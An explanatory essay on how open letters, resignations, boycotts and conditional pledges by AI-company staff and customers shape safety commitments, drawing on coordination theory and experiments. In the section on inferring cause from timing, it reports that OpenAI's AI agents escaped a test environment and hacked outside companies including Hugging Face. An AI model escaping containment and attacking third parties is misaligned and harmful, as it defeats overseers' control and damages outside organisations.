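# How coordinated public signalling by employees and customers influences AI companies' safety commitments

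## What can employees and customers ask of an AI company, and what can they withhold?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. These companies make safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will develop, test, release or sell AI. Most are voluntary, and the company that made one can usually revise it.

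Employees, customers and investors sometimes use coordinated signals to try to change an AI company's safety commitments or hold the company to them. A coordinated signal is a jointly planned public act by many people, such as an open letter or boycott, that shows how many object to a practice and how strongly.

### What the companies promise

Some commitments are set out in published safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists extra safeguards that the company must introduce as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework, and the company says that tests by outside laboratories supplement its own evaluations under it. These frameworks leave room for judgement about when a model has reached a threshold.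 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

A red line is a use or act that a company says it will not permit under any circumstances. Anthropic held to two in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, refusing to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in support, as Axios reported in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A red line in a sales contract is tested sooner than a framework, because a particular buyer wants what the company refuses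 to allow.

Strong promises of outside evaluation are newer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside the company with access close to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment.

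A firm promise to slow or pause is harder to find. Amodei wrote in the same essay that the industry must improve its models more slowly, but the only step Anthropic took on by itself was the evaluators. Limits on pace were to wait for coordination among companies, some of which would need government support. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei did not explain how the company would find this out. The objection seems right. The promise depends on the company's own belief, so an outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken it.

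The law covers a small part of what employees and customers can ask for. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, a California statute on advanced AI. Mowshowitz points out that the company keeps this document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company will write one document to satisfy the law and another that states what it really intends. In September 2026, several laboratories signed a White House accord that commits them to independent auditors. That oversight is voluntary, as Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish.

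With courts and regulators mostly absent, the penalty for breaking a promise has to come from people the company needs. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice, and he writes that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He names no practice or rival in this passage, and the story makes his own strategy look good. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters to recruits. Rob Wiblin, a critic of the laboratories, describes much the same mechanism in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He writes that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys"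 and that hiring will suffer. Agreement between an executive and a critic gives the mechanism some support, though neither measures it.

### Who can withhold what

Researchers have the most obvious leverage, since few people can do their work. A post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favours staff organising, estimates that a good AI researcher is worth tens of millions of dollars. It argues that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave, their employer would want to negotiate even if labour law didn't require it. This leverage may be temporary, since the same post says that AI systems that automate research could start to make these employees obsolete within a year or so.

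Researchers also know things that outsiders do not. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter, six of them anonymously. They argued that without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies, as The Hill reported.

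Researchers are not a bloc. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives at both companies were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted to pause training. The strength of a threat to withhold research labour depends on the share of researchers who would carry it out, and management and the researchers themselves may not know that share.

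Other staff can withhold the work that keeps an office running. In September 2026 about 14,000 security officers, who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce, authorised a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for staffing agencies, and their complaint was about unfair labour practices, not AI safety. The guards have numbers and a union, but they are far easier to replace than researchers. Silicon Valley's white-collar staff are harder to replace but mostly not unionised, though KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) counts AI among their new reasons to join a union.

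Consumers can withhold subscriptions and use. Each consumer accounts for very little revenue, and a company that sees only a cancellation cannot tell whether the customer is protesting or has found a cheaper product. Business buyers are fewer and spend more, so losing even one can matter, and they can write conditions into a contract.

Customers can also use their buying power against safety commitments. When Anthropic kept such a commitment by refusing the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon punished the company by designating it a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, as TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

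Investors can withhold capital, and those with voting shares can vote against management. A shareholder worried about a catastrophic accident might want restraint, while one who bought for growth might want the next model sooner. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a possible public share sale, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes an unresolved tension between that step and the company's call for slower development.

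### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organisation, or customers of a failing firm, can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Most forms of pressure on AI companies are exit, voice or a combination of the two.

| Form | Who uses it | Exit or voice | What the company loses at once |
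|---|---|---|---|
| Internal petition | Staff | Voice, addressed to management | Nothing directly |
| Open letter | Staff, sometimes across several companies | Voice, in public | Nothing directly, though its reputation may suffer |
| Walkout | Staff | Voice, with a brief withdrawal of labour | Hours of work |
| Resignation | Staff | Exit, and also voice if the person explains it publicly | A worker and what that worker knows |
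| Boycott | Consumers and business buyers | Exit, usually with a demand attached | Revenue |
| Union drive | Staff | Voice, through a lasting organisation | Nothing at first; later it may face a strike |

Exit without explanation communicates poorly because a manager can put an engineer's departure down to pay. When recruits state their reasons for choosing between employers, as Amodei requested, their choice becomes voice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly explained why, combined exit and voice, and an observer might believe him partly because he gave up his job. Signing an open letter requires less sacrifice, but it lets colleagues see how many others agree.

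Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. AI safety staff have been debating whether to stay or go. Astral Codex Ten describes one set of organisers who plan to stay and build employee groups, and another who advise people on whistleblowing or quitting. The post also mentions a middle course, threatening to quit unless the company grants a specific demand. That threat works only if the employee is willing to leave and also willing to stay if the company gives way.

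### Four kinds of result

These campaigns can lead a company to make a statement, make a written commitment, change its conduct, or accept an arrangement that outsiders can check or enforce. These steps differ greatly in value, but accounts of the campaigns often don't distinguish between them. There were examples of all four in 2026.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a request that the US government help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the request in a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company said it believed the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the government. It gave no date, no measure of when that point had come,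 and no action that it would take alone.

Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators was a written commitment because it named something Anthropic would do. Anthropic announced the change of conduct on 15 October, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

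Under the terms of that access, it reaches the fourth step, at least for checking. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits.

A separate METR project, which began earlier in the year, illustrates how much redaction can matter. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers could learn METR's conclusions and what kinds of evidence were missing, but they could not retrace the reasoning. Outsiders also had no power to make Anthropic act on a finding.

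OpenAI made the same promise but made less progress on it. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

A company can likewise call for a slowdown while speeding up its own work. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Most of that year came before Amodei's September essay calling for a slower industry, so the figure does not show a broken promise. It is a good reason to record the essay's call as a statement rather than a change in conduct until someone measures a slower pace.

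Signature counts don't belong on this scale because they measure how many people object, not what the company did next. The letter on military AI grew from just over 200 signatures to nearly a thousand while the signatories' employers were reportedly still negotiating with the Pentagon. *Pacing the Frontier* had more signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but its request went to Washington, so a laboratory could welcome all of them without changing any of its training runs.

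### Inferring cause from timing

Even when a company clearly changes its conduct, the cause can be hard to identify, because pressure from staff seldom arrives alone. The summer of 2026 is a difficult case. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that the employees' petition appeared a week later. Coxon's resignation followed, then Amodei's essay on 12 September, then the White House accord and a federal investigation of the industry. Someone who looked only at the petition and the evaluator promise, which came less than seven weeks apart, could easily conclude that the petition led to the promise.

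Amodei himself attributed his change of mind to a sharp acceleration in AI progress since about the summer and to his alarm at the Hugging Face incident. He did not mention pressure from employees, although he borrowed the petition's name for his plan and linked to it. His account does not settle whether employees influenced him, since a chief executive has reason to present a concession as his own idea. The newsletter writer Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people read Amodei's essay less charitably, including as marketing ahead of a share sale.

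Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, so the petition was not simply pressure from below, either. His own evaluator pledge has at least two possible causes, because it matched a rival's offer and, by his account, followed weeks of discussion inside OpenAI about pacing. By November the White House accord had become a third possible cause, since OpenAI presented its agreements with assessors as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz observed, did not mention Altman's pledge.

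Some work that looks like a response had also started earlier. OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR's study of research speed began well before the evaluator commitment.

A commitment that follows public pressure is therefore only weak evidence that the pressure caused it. The evidence is stronger when the company grants the specific thing people asked for, when a similar company under less pressure does not, or when people involved in the decision cite the pressure as a reason. It is stronger still if the company's commercial interest pointed the other way. The evaluator promise only partly meets the first test as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, because the signatories asked the government for the means to slow development and Anthropic offered outsiders a way to check on Anthropic.

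## Why does opposition have to be visible to count?

Most of a company's staff can object to a decision but still carry it out in silence because each wrongly believes that few others object. Each may be acting sensibly given that belief, which a public count of objectors can sometimes correct.

### How a majority stays silent

Suppose many employees think a contract is wrong but worry that saying so will mark them as difficult. Some keep quiet in meetings and others praise the contract. The economist Timur Kuran calls the second response preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold because of social or professional pressure. Colleagues can judge only from what they see and hear, so they conclude that most people approve. Speaking up then seems riskier, so employees stay silent, and their colleagues take the silence as further approval.

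Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) cites a 1972 survey in which 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area favoured it. Kuran and others have similarly explained the sudden collapse of eastern Europe's communist governments, arguing that many citizens were dissatisfied but few knew how many others were.

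In a hypothetical company of 100 people, 60 object to a decision, but each of them believes that only 20 do. Speaking is safe only if at least 40 people speak, because management can punish a small group but not a large one. Each objector expects at most 20 people to speak, so all 60 stay quiet, even though they have 20 more people than they need to speak safely.

Now suppose someone runs an anonymous poll and privately gives each objector the true figure, without mentioning that the others are getting it too. Each objector then knows that 60 people object, but assumes that the other 59 still believe the old figure and will stay quiet, so speaking still looks unsafe.

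If the pollster announces the figure at a staff meeting, each objector learns the number and sees the others learn it. Each can then reasonably expect at least 40 people to speak.

| What happens | What each objector expects | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| No count | At most 20 people will speak | 0 |
| Each objector privately learns that 60 object | The others still believe the figure is 20 and will stay quiet | 0 |
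| Everyone hears the count together | Enough others may speak to make it safe | Up to 60 |

The figure in the last row is "up to 60" because the announcement does not force anyone to act. If every objector still expects the others to stay silent, silence remains the safe choice for each of them.

The meeting turned the figure into common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, knew that everyone else knew it, and so on. Chwe credits the philosopher David Lewis with the first explicit account, in 1969, of why coordination needs common knowledge. If each of us will act only when the other does, I need to know what you know, including what you know about me.

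### Sixty emails and one list

The same logic explains why private complaints differ from an open letter. If the 60 objectors each write privately to management, management can count the emails, but the staff don't learn how many others object. Management can answer each person separately, and each can go on thinking that they are nearly alone. If the same 60 people sign a public letter, management learns little that it could not have worked out from the emails, but every signatory can see the other 59 names.

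Chwe compares this to the difference between copying people openly on an email and blind-copying them. The recipients read the same words either way, but only the open copy shows them who else is reading. Reaching more people does not fix the problem. During the 1996 Republican primary, a firm working for Bob Dole telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. Dole's campaign defended the calls by saying they matched its television advertisements. Chwe answers that someone watching an advertisement knows others are watching it, while someone who took a call had little idea whether anyone else had received one.

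Candid conversation between colleagues helps, but it can leave them unsure what others know. Chwe tells of a man who came out as gay to his friends one at a time and asked the first two not to discuss it. For a while, each friend kept a secret that the others already knew. Similarly, employees who confide their doubts over lunch may each know a few other doubters without knowing how many there are in total. Close-knit groups do better, because people whose friends know one another have a better idea of what their friends know. A public list matters most to people who lack those ties, such as staff in distant offices or at rival companies.

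Institutions can avoid opposition by making changes gradually. When the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, major riots followed. It later shrank the loaves gradually and replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Each customer could notice a smaller loaf without knowing how many others had noticed. A company that weakens a safety framework through a series of small edits might avoid opposition in the same way, whether or not it intends to. If an employee publicly compares the old and new versions, colleagues are more likely to notice the change and will find it harder to pretend they haven't.

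### What theory predicts about public information

Research in global games, a branch of economics, suggests that public information does not always help people who want to act together. The best-known application, by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, concerns currency traders deciding whether to bet against a central bank. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001) set out the argument and then tested it in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*.

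A trader who attacks the currency pays a cost, and earns a reward only if enough others attack too. If the economy is very weak, the currency will fall whatever any one trader does, and if it is very strong, no attack can pay. In between, if everyone can see exactly how strong the economy is, either all the traders attack or none do, and each outcome is self-fulfilling because traders do what they expect the others to do. We cannot tell from theory alone which will happen.

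Morris and Shin replaced the shared view with slightly inaccurate private estimates. Each trader now has to ask what the others' estimates might be, and that reasoning leaves only one outcome: everyone attacks if their estimate is on the weak side of a particular threshold. A trader exactly at the threshold has no idea whether other traders' estimates are higher or lower. For her, any share of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to attack. If success requires a share *a* of the traders, she puts the chance of success at 1 − *a*. She is indifferent between attacking and holding back when

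(1 − *a*) × reward = cost.

In the company of 100, success requires 40 people, or a share of 0.4. Someone reasoning this way would see a 60 per cent chance of success and would join if success were worth more to them than about 1.7 times what they would lose by taking part. If success required 80 people, they would see a 20 per cent chance, and success would have to be worth more than five times that loss.

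The comparison with a workplace is loose, because the traders are unsure about the economy, whereas the 60 objectors are wrong about each other. The theory is still a useful corrective, because a public signal can coordinate people on staying silent as easily as on acting. It also shows that people can act together without common knowledge if each has a good enough private reason to expect success. The theory predicts a single outcome only when private estimates are precise enough relative to public information.

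### What happened when researchers tried it

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker paired online participants as a butcher and a baker in a market game. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to work with the other, making hot dogs and buns, for a larger one. The researchers varied what players knew about this opportunity. Some knew about it but not whether their partner did. Others knew that their partner knew, and a third group also knew that their partner knew that they knew. In the common knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the opportunity to both players.

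According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, the team ran four experiments with 1,033 people. Thomas said in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15 per cent of players tried to cooperate with private knowledge, about 50 per cent with shared knowledge and about 85 per cent with common knowledge. The private condition resembles the second row of the table above, where people know the facts but not what others know. Players were less strict than the theory, since about half tried to cooperate with only shared knowledge.

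Heinemann and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They recruited 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona for 25 sessions of 15 people. In each decision, a student chose between a sure payment and a risky option that paid more only if enough of the group chose it. The higher the possible reward, the fewer students had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In most sessions, a reward of 40 points required ten students, and a reward of 50 required eight. In 13 sessions, everyone saw the exact reward. In the other 12, each student saw a private estimate of it that could be off by up to 10 points.

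Students in both kinds of session soon settled on a threshold, choosing the risky option above it and the sure payment below it. Public information lowered the threshold by an average of 2.45 points on a scale from 10 to 90. This reduction was statistically significant but raised the probability of successful joint action by only about three percentage points. Public information did not make outcomes less predictable, although the theory of two self-fulfilling outcomes had led some economists to fear it would. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), describes the differences in behaviour as small.

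The two results can be reconciled because the participants lacked different information. Thomas's players in the private condition did not know whether their partner had heard anything. Every student in the other experiment knew that all 15 had received roughly similar information, and saw after each round how many had taken the risk. They knew that others faced the same choice and lacked only a precise number. Organisers would probably gain more from showing isolated objectors that others are also deciding whether to act than from refining an estimate that is already well known.

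When the sure payment was low, students also set their thresholds about 5 points lower if they had first played the version with a high sure payment, which needed fewer people to succeed. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that seeing the group coordinate in the easier version may have made them trust it more. This effect was about twice as large as the effect of public information, which gives some support to making a modest request before a difficult one.

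A third study, *You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013), points the other way. The researchers gave players advice in a game where the lowest choice in the group limits what everyone can earn. They expected the advice to work best when it was common knowledge, but under some conditions players coordinated more often when they knew only that everyone had the advice and that everyone knew this.

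A common objection to the idea of common knowledge is that nobody reasons through endless layers of "I know that you know". *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) proposes that people take a shortcut. They notice that an event happened in the open and infer that everyone present can count on everyone else's awareness of it. The researchers described events such as a car crash to participants and asked what the characters could believe about each other's beliefs. When two neighbours had watched the crash together, 63 per cent of participants judged that any number of layers was justified. When one neighbour had learned of it without the other's knowledge, 23 per cent still made that judgement, incorrectly. Members of a safety team could make the same mistake by assuming that a worry they all share is common knowledge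 across the company.

### What a correction changed in Riyadh

The experiments so far gave people accurate or inaccurate information about a game. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied a real case of pluralistic ignorance. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, and each session brought together 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed, even though participants earned money for accurate guesses and knew about half of the other men on average.

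The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number for their session. At the end, each man could take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. Among men who were not told the number, 23 per cent chose the service. Being told raised that share by 9 percentage points, and all of the increase came from men who had underestimated support. Three to five months later, 6 per cent of the wives of men who were not told had applied for a job outside the home, and 1 per cent had interviewed for one. Those shares were 10 and 5 percentage points higher among wives of men who were told. The study was too small to show whether more of them were employed.

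The 87 per cent does not seem to come from men giving polite answers. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, which used a method that hid each man's answer from the researchers, support was still 80 per cent. In another survey, men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives were nearly right about others' views, while men who rarely discussed it were badly wrong. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later study of students at King Saud University, largely replicated the underestimate but found markedly different patterns on questions about the effect of women's work on family life. How wrong people are about their neighbours' views can therefore differ even between closely related questions.

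A private correction was enough to change behaviour in Riyadh, unlike in the 100-person company, because each man could act alone. He could sign his wife up without waiting for anyone else, and only had to believe that his neighbours would not disapprove. An employee considering a walkout needs others to walk out as well. Private figures from a staff survey might therefore encourage people to raise concerns in meetings or ask for a transfer, but have less effect on actions that need many participants.

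### How much of this applies at an AI company

Some of the Saudi evidence should apply well to AI companies. Their staff often have reasons to avoid discussing a contract or a training run with colleagues, and in the Saudi survey, rare discussion was associated with large errors about others' views. A count of supporters will probably not move people who already know how much support they have, so its effect depends on how wrong staff are at the start. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Shaping gender norms* suggests that employers experiment with how they report the results of staff attitude surveys, but says more research is needed to learn whether behaviour would then change as it did in Saudi Arabia.

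The experiments also leave out other features of a workplace. The butcher and baker had no boss trying to keep them apart, and the central bank in the students' game was a formula rather than a player who could respond. At a company, managers can also read a public list and reassure or threaten the people on it. A student who guessed wrong lost a few points, while an employee could lose a job, unvested shares or a work visa.

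In the games, each player is glad to act if enough others do. Chwe distinguishes this coordination problem from a free-rider problem, in which each person would rather leave the work to others, even knowing that they will act. Campaigns for safety commitments involve some of both. If 60 colleagues win a stronger testing policy, everyone at the company gets it, including people who shared their concerns but never signed. Publishing the number of signatures gives nervous employees a reason to join, but it also gives those content to let others take the risk a reason to stay out.

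The example also assumed that the objectors were a majority. They may not be at a real laboratory, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly split. Counting the objectors could therefore show that staff really disagree as easily as it could reveal hidden agreement.

### What the organisers say they want

Organisers of AI letters have said they want to make shared concern visible. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Center acknowledged in its introduction that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

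The statement's brevity suited that purpose. It proposed no law, pause or test, so people who disagreed about all three could sign. But readers could tell only that the signatories agreed on one sentence, not which of them would support a specific restriction or give up anything to get one.

"We Will Not Be Divided", the 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI staff about military AI, accused government officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that its rival would accept the Pentagon's terms. In a passage quoted by TechRadar, the staff argued that this could succeed only while people at the two companies were unaware of each other's positions, and they described the letter as a way to create shared understanding. The problem they described closely matches the 100-person example, but the letter could only partly solve it. The letter showed Google's staff where some of OpenAI's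 staff stood, but executives sign the contracts, and it could not show Google's executives what OpenAI's executives would agree to.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started the laboratory Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. Using the technical term, he commented that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate as AI research becomes automated, CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

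These statements show what the organisers intended, but not whether the letters changed what anyone believed about their colleagues. Showing that would take a survey before and after. The military letter's growth after its release fits the theory that early signatures reassured later signatories, but a simpler explanation is that more people heard about the letter.

### When the count is thin

A public list can also hurt the people who publish it. In the example of the company of 100, suppose organisers post a letter before the 60 objectors know about each other. Twenty-five sign and 35 wait to see what happens. The signatories are now exposed and need 15 more people to sign before they are safe. The 35 see the low number and decide they were right to wait. Management, which may have feared a much larger revolt, learns that only 25 people were willing to sign, and everyone knows that management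 has learned this.

The 25 names prove that at least 25 people object, but they are much weaker evidence of the maximum number who do. Someone who has not signed may disagree with the letter, may be afraid to sign or may never have seen it. A manager who wants to dismiss the letter can treat all of these people as satisfied. How large the opposition looks also depends on the group it is compared with. The military letter's nearly one thousand signatures are few compared with Google's workforce alone, which is well over 100,000 people. They may still be a lot if many of the signatories belong to the much smaller group that builds the models.

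There is little direct evidence on how people react to a disappointing count. The closest result comes from Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that learning the true level of support did not change sign-ups among men who had not underestimated it. Some of those men had presumably guessed too high, so the news was mildly disappointing, but they still learned that a large majority agreed with them. An employee who hoped for 60 names and sees 25 gets much worse news.

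Organisers can reduce the risk of signing publicly by first finding out how many people object, or by withholding names until there are enough. An anonymous poll exposes nobody, but management can more easily question whether its respondents are real or representative. Named signatures are harder to dismiss, but the first people to sign do so without the numbers that are supposed to protect them.

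## How do people who will not act alone come to act together?

Organisers can protect the first people to sign a letter by changing the order in which people commit or by reducing the risk of committing early.

### How one person can stop a crowd

A person's participation threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, uses this idea to model group behavior, with a riot as an example. There are 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with a threshold of 2 to join. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

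If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is left who will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A reporter who saw only the results would probably describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens with one vandal among them.

Granovetter also considered a more realistic crowd of 100 people, whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. He varied only how widely the thresholds were spread. With a narrow spread, almost nobody rioted. As the spread widened, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12. A small difference in the mix of people can therefore matter more than their average willingness, and organisers rarely know the mix.

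People with strong convictions can still have high thresholds. An engineer whose visa depends on her job may care more about a safety policy than a wealthy colleague who signs first. Events also change thresholds. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about their dismissal from OpenAI had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, some of those colleagues would now want more people to sign before they do.

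The rioters in Granovetter's model react to the number of participants they can see, whereas an employee may sign early because she expects others to follow. His basic version also counts every participant equally, though he considered versions in which friends carry more weight. At an AI company, a chief scientist's name might reassure a junior researcher as much as the names of 20 strangers.

### Why organisers collect names before they publish

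Suppose 60 people at a company of 100 agree with a letter. Five will sign whatever happens, 15 will sign only if at least ten others do, and 40 will sign only if at least 20 others do. If the organisers post the letter and let people add their names one by one, the first five sign and nobody else does.

The organisers could instead approach the first two groups privately and promise to publish nothing until they have 20 names. Each of the 15 cautious people can then agree, because each would appear beside 19 others. The organisers publish the letter with 20 names, which is enough for the remaining 40 to be willing to sign. This procedure could produce up to 60 signatures instead of five, without anyone changing their opinion.

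*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition to the US government, was published with a large first batch of signatures. It had 1,134 on the day of publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 five days later, according to Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). About 86 per cent of the names on the later list were therefore there from the first day, and few signatories ever had to appear on a short public list.

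"We Will Not Be Divided", the February letter on military AI, gathered most of its signatures in public. The Decoder counted about 225 names early on, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. The organisers were responding to a negotiation already under way and had less time to collect names quietly. A letter can therefore start small and grow, at least when the news keeps drawing attention to it.

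Private recruitment has drawbacks. Organisers tend to begin with people they know, so staff in other offices may not hear of the letter until it appears. Each person they approach could also leak it. The first people asked have the most chance to change the text, because later signatories usually receive the final version.

### Promises that take effect together

A conditional pledge makes the organisers' private promise into an explicit rule. It is also called an assurance contract, and it works like this:

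1. The organiser states the act, the number of people needed, who counts towards that number, and a deadline.
2. Each person promises to act if enough others make the same promise.
3. At the deadline, the organiser counts the promises.
4. If there are enough, everyone acts. If there are too few, every promise lapses.

Someone who joins a walkout that attracts only ten people may lose a great deal, while someone who pledges to join only if 40 people do loses very little when the drive falls short. The pledge removes most of the danger of being early, but it gives nobody a strong reason to pledge. A drive can fail just because everyone expects it to, since pledging would then have the same result as ignoring it.

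How a pledge is enforced depends on what people have pledged to do. If they have signed a statement, the organiser can publish their signatures when the condition is met, and they don't need to do anything more. But people who promised to walk out, resign or march still have to do it on the day, and may find they are less willing than they thought.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has used a conditional pledge for a march in Washington, D.C. It asks people to promise to attend once 100,000 have signed up. The condition is meant to spare supporters from travelling across the country to stand in a small crowd, but clicking a button takes much less effort than making the trip. If the pledge filled and one person in five came, 20,000 people would be at a march a fifth the size of the one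 they had agreed to join. A target of that size also takes a long time to reach, and early supporters may move, lose interest or change their minds in the meantime. MIRI could first hold a smaller event to test whether people keep their pledges, though a poor turnout there would discourage people from joining the larger one.

Companies face a similar problem with each other. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Fortune explained that the missing tools would verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A conditional pledge among laboratories would need both functions, so the employees were asking for a way to let their employers make one.

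### Paying people when the campaign fails

In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a way to stop people ignoring a conditional pledge. The organiser promises to pay everyone who accepts the pledge a small sum if too few people accept it. Tabarrok was writing about public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them.

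Suppose ten neighbours would each gain 100 dollars from a new streetlight, and the organiser will build it if all ten agree to pay 60. Anyone who agrees gets 5 dollars if the plan fails. One neighbour's choices look like this:

| What the other nine do | She accepts | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All nine accept | Gains 100 − 60 = 40 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | Gains 5 | 0 |

She does better by accepting, whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for every neighbour, so all ten accept and the organiser pays no bonuses. Without the bonus, both entries in the second row would be 0, and a neighbour who expected failure would have no reason to accept.

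If the organiser needs only eight of the ten, accepting is no longer the best choice in every case. A neighbour who knows that eight others have accepted gains 40 by joining them and 100 by refusing, because she gets the light without paying. The plan can still succeed, because with seven acceptances each remaining neighbour would rather be the eighth than have no light, and with fewer than seven she would want the bonus. If everyone knows what the light is worth to the others and settles on a definite choice, exactly eight accept. But the neighbours may all hope to be among the two who don't pay.

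The organiser also takes a risk, since in the ten-person version she could owe as much as 45 dollars if nine accept and one refuses. Tabarrok suggests that an entrepreneur would accept this risk because she could charge somewhat more than the light costs and keep the difference when the plan succeeds. She would need a good idea of how much people want the light.

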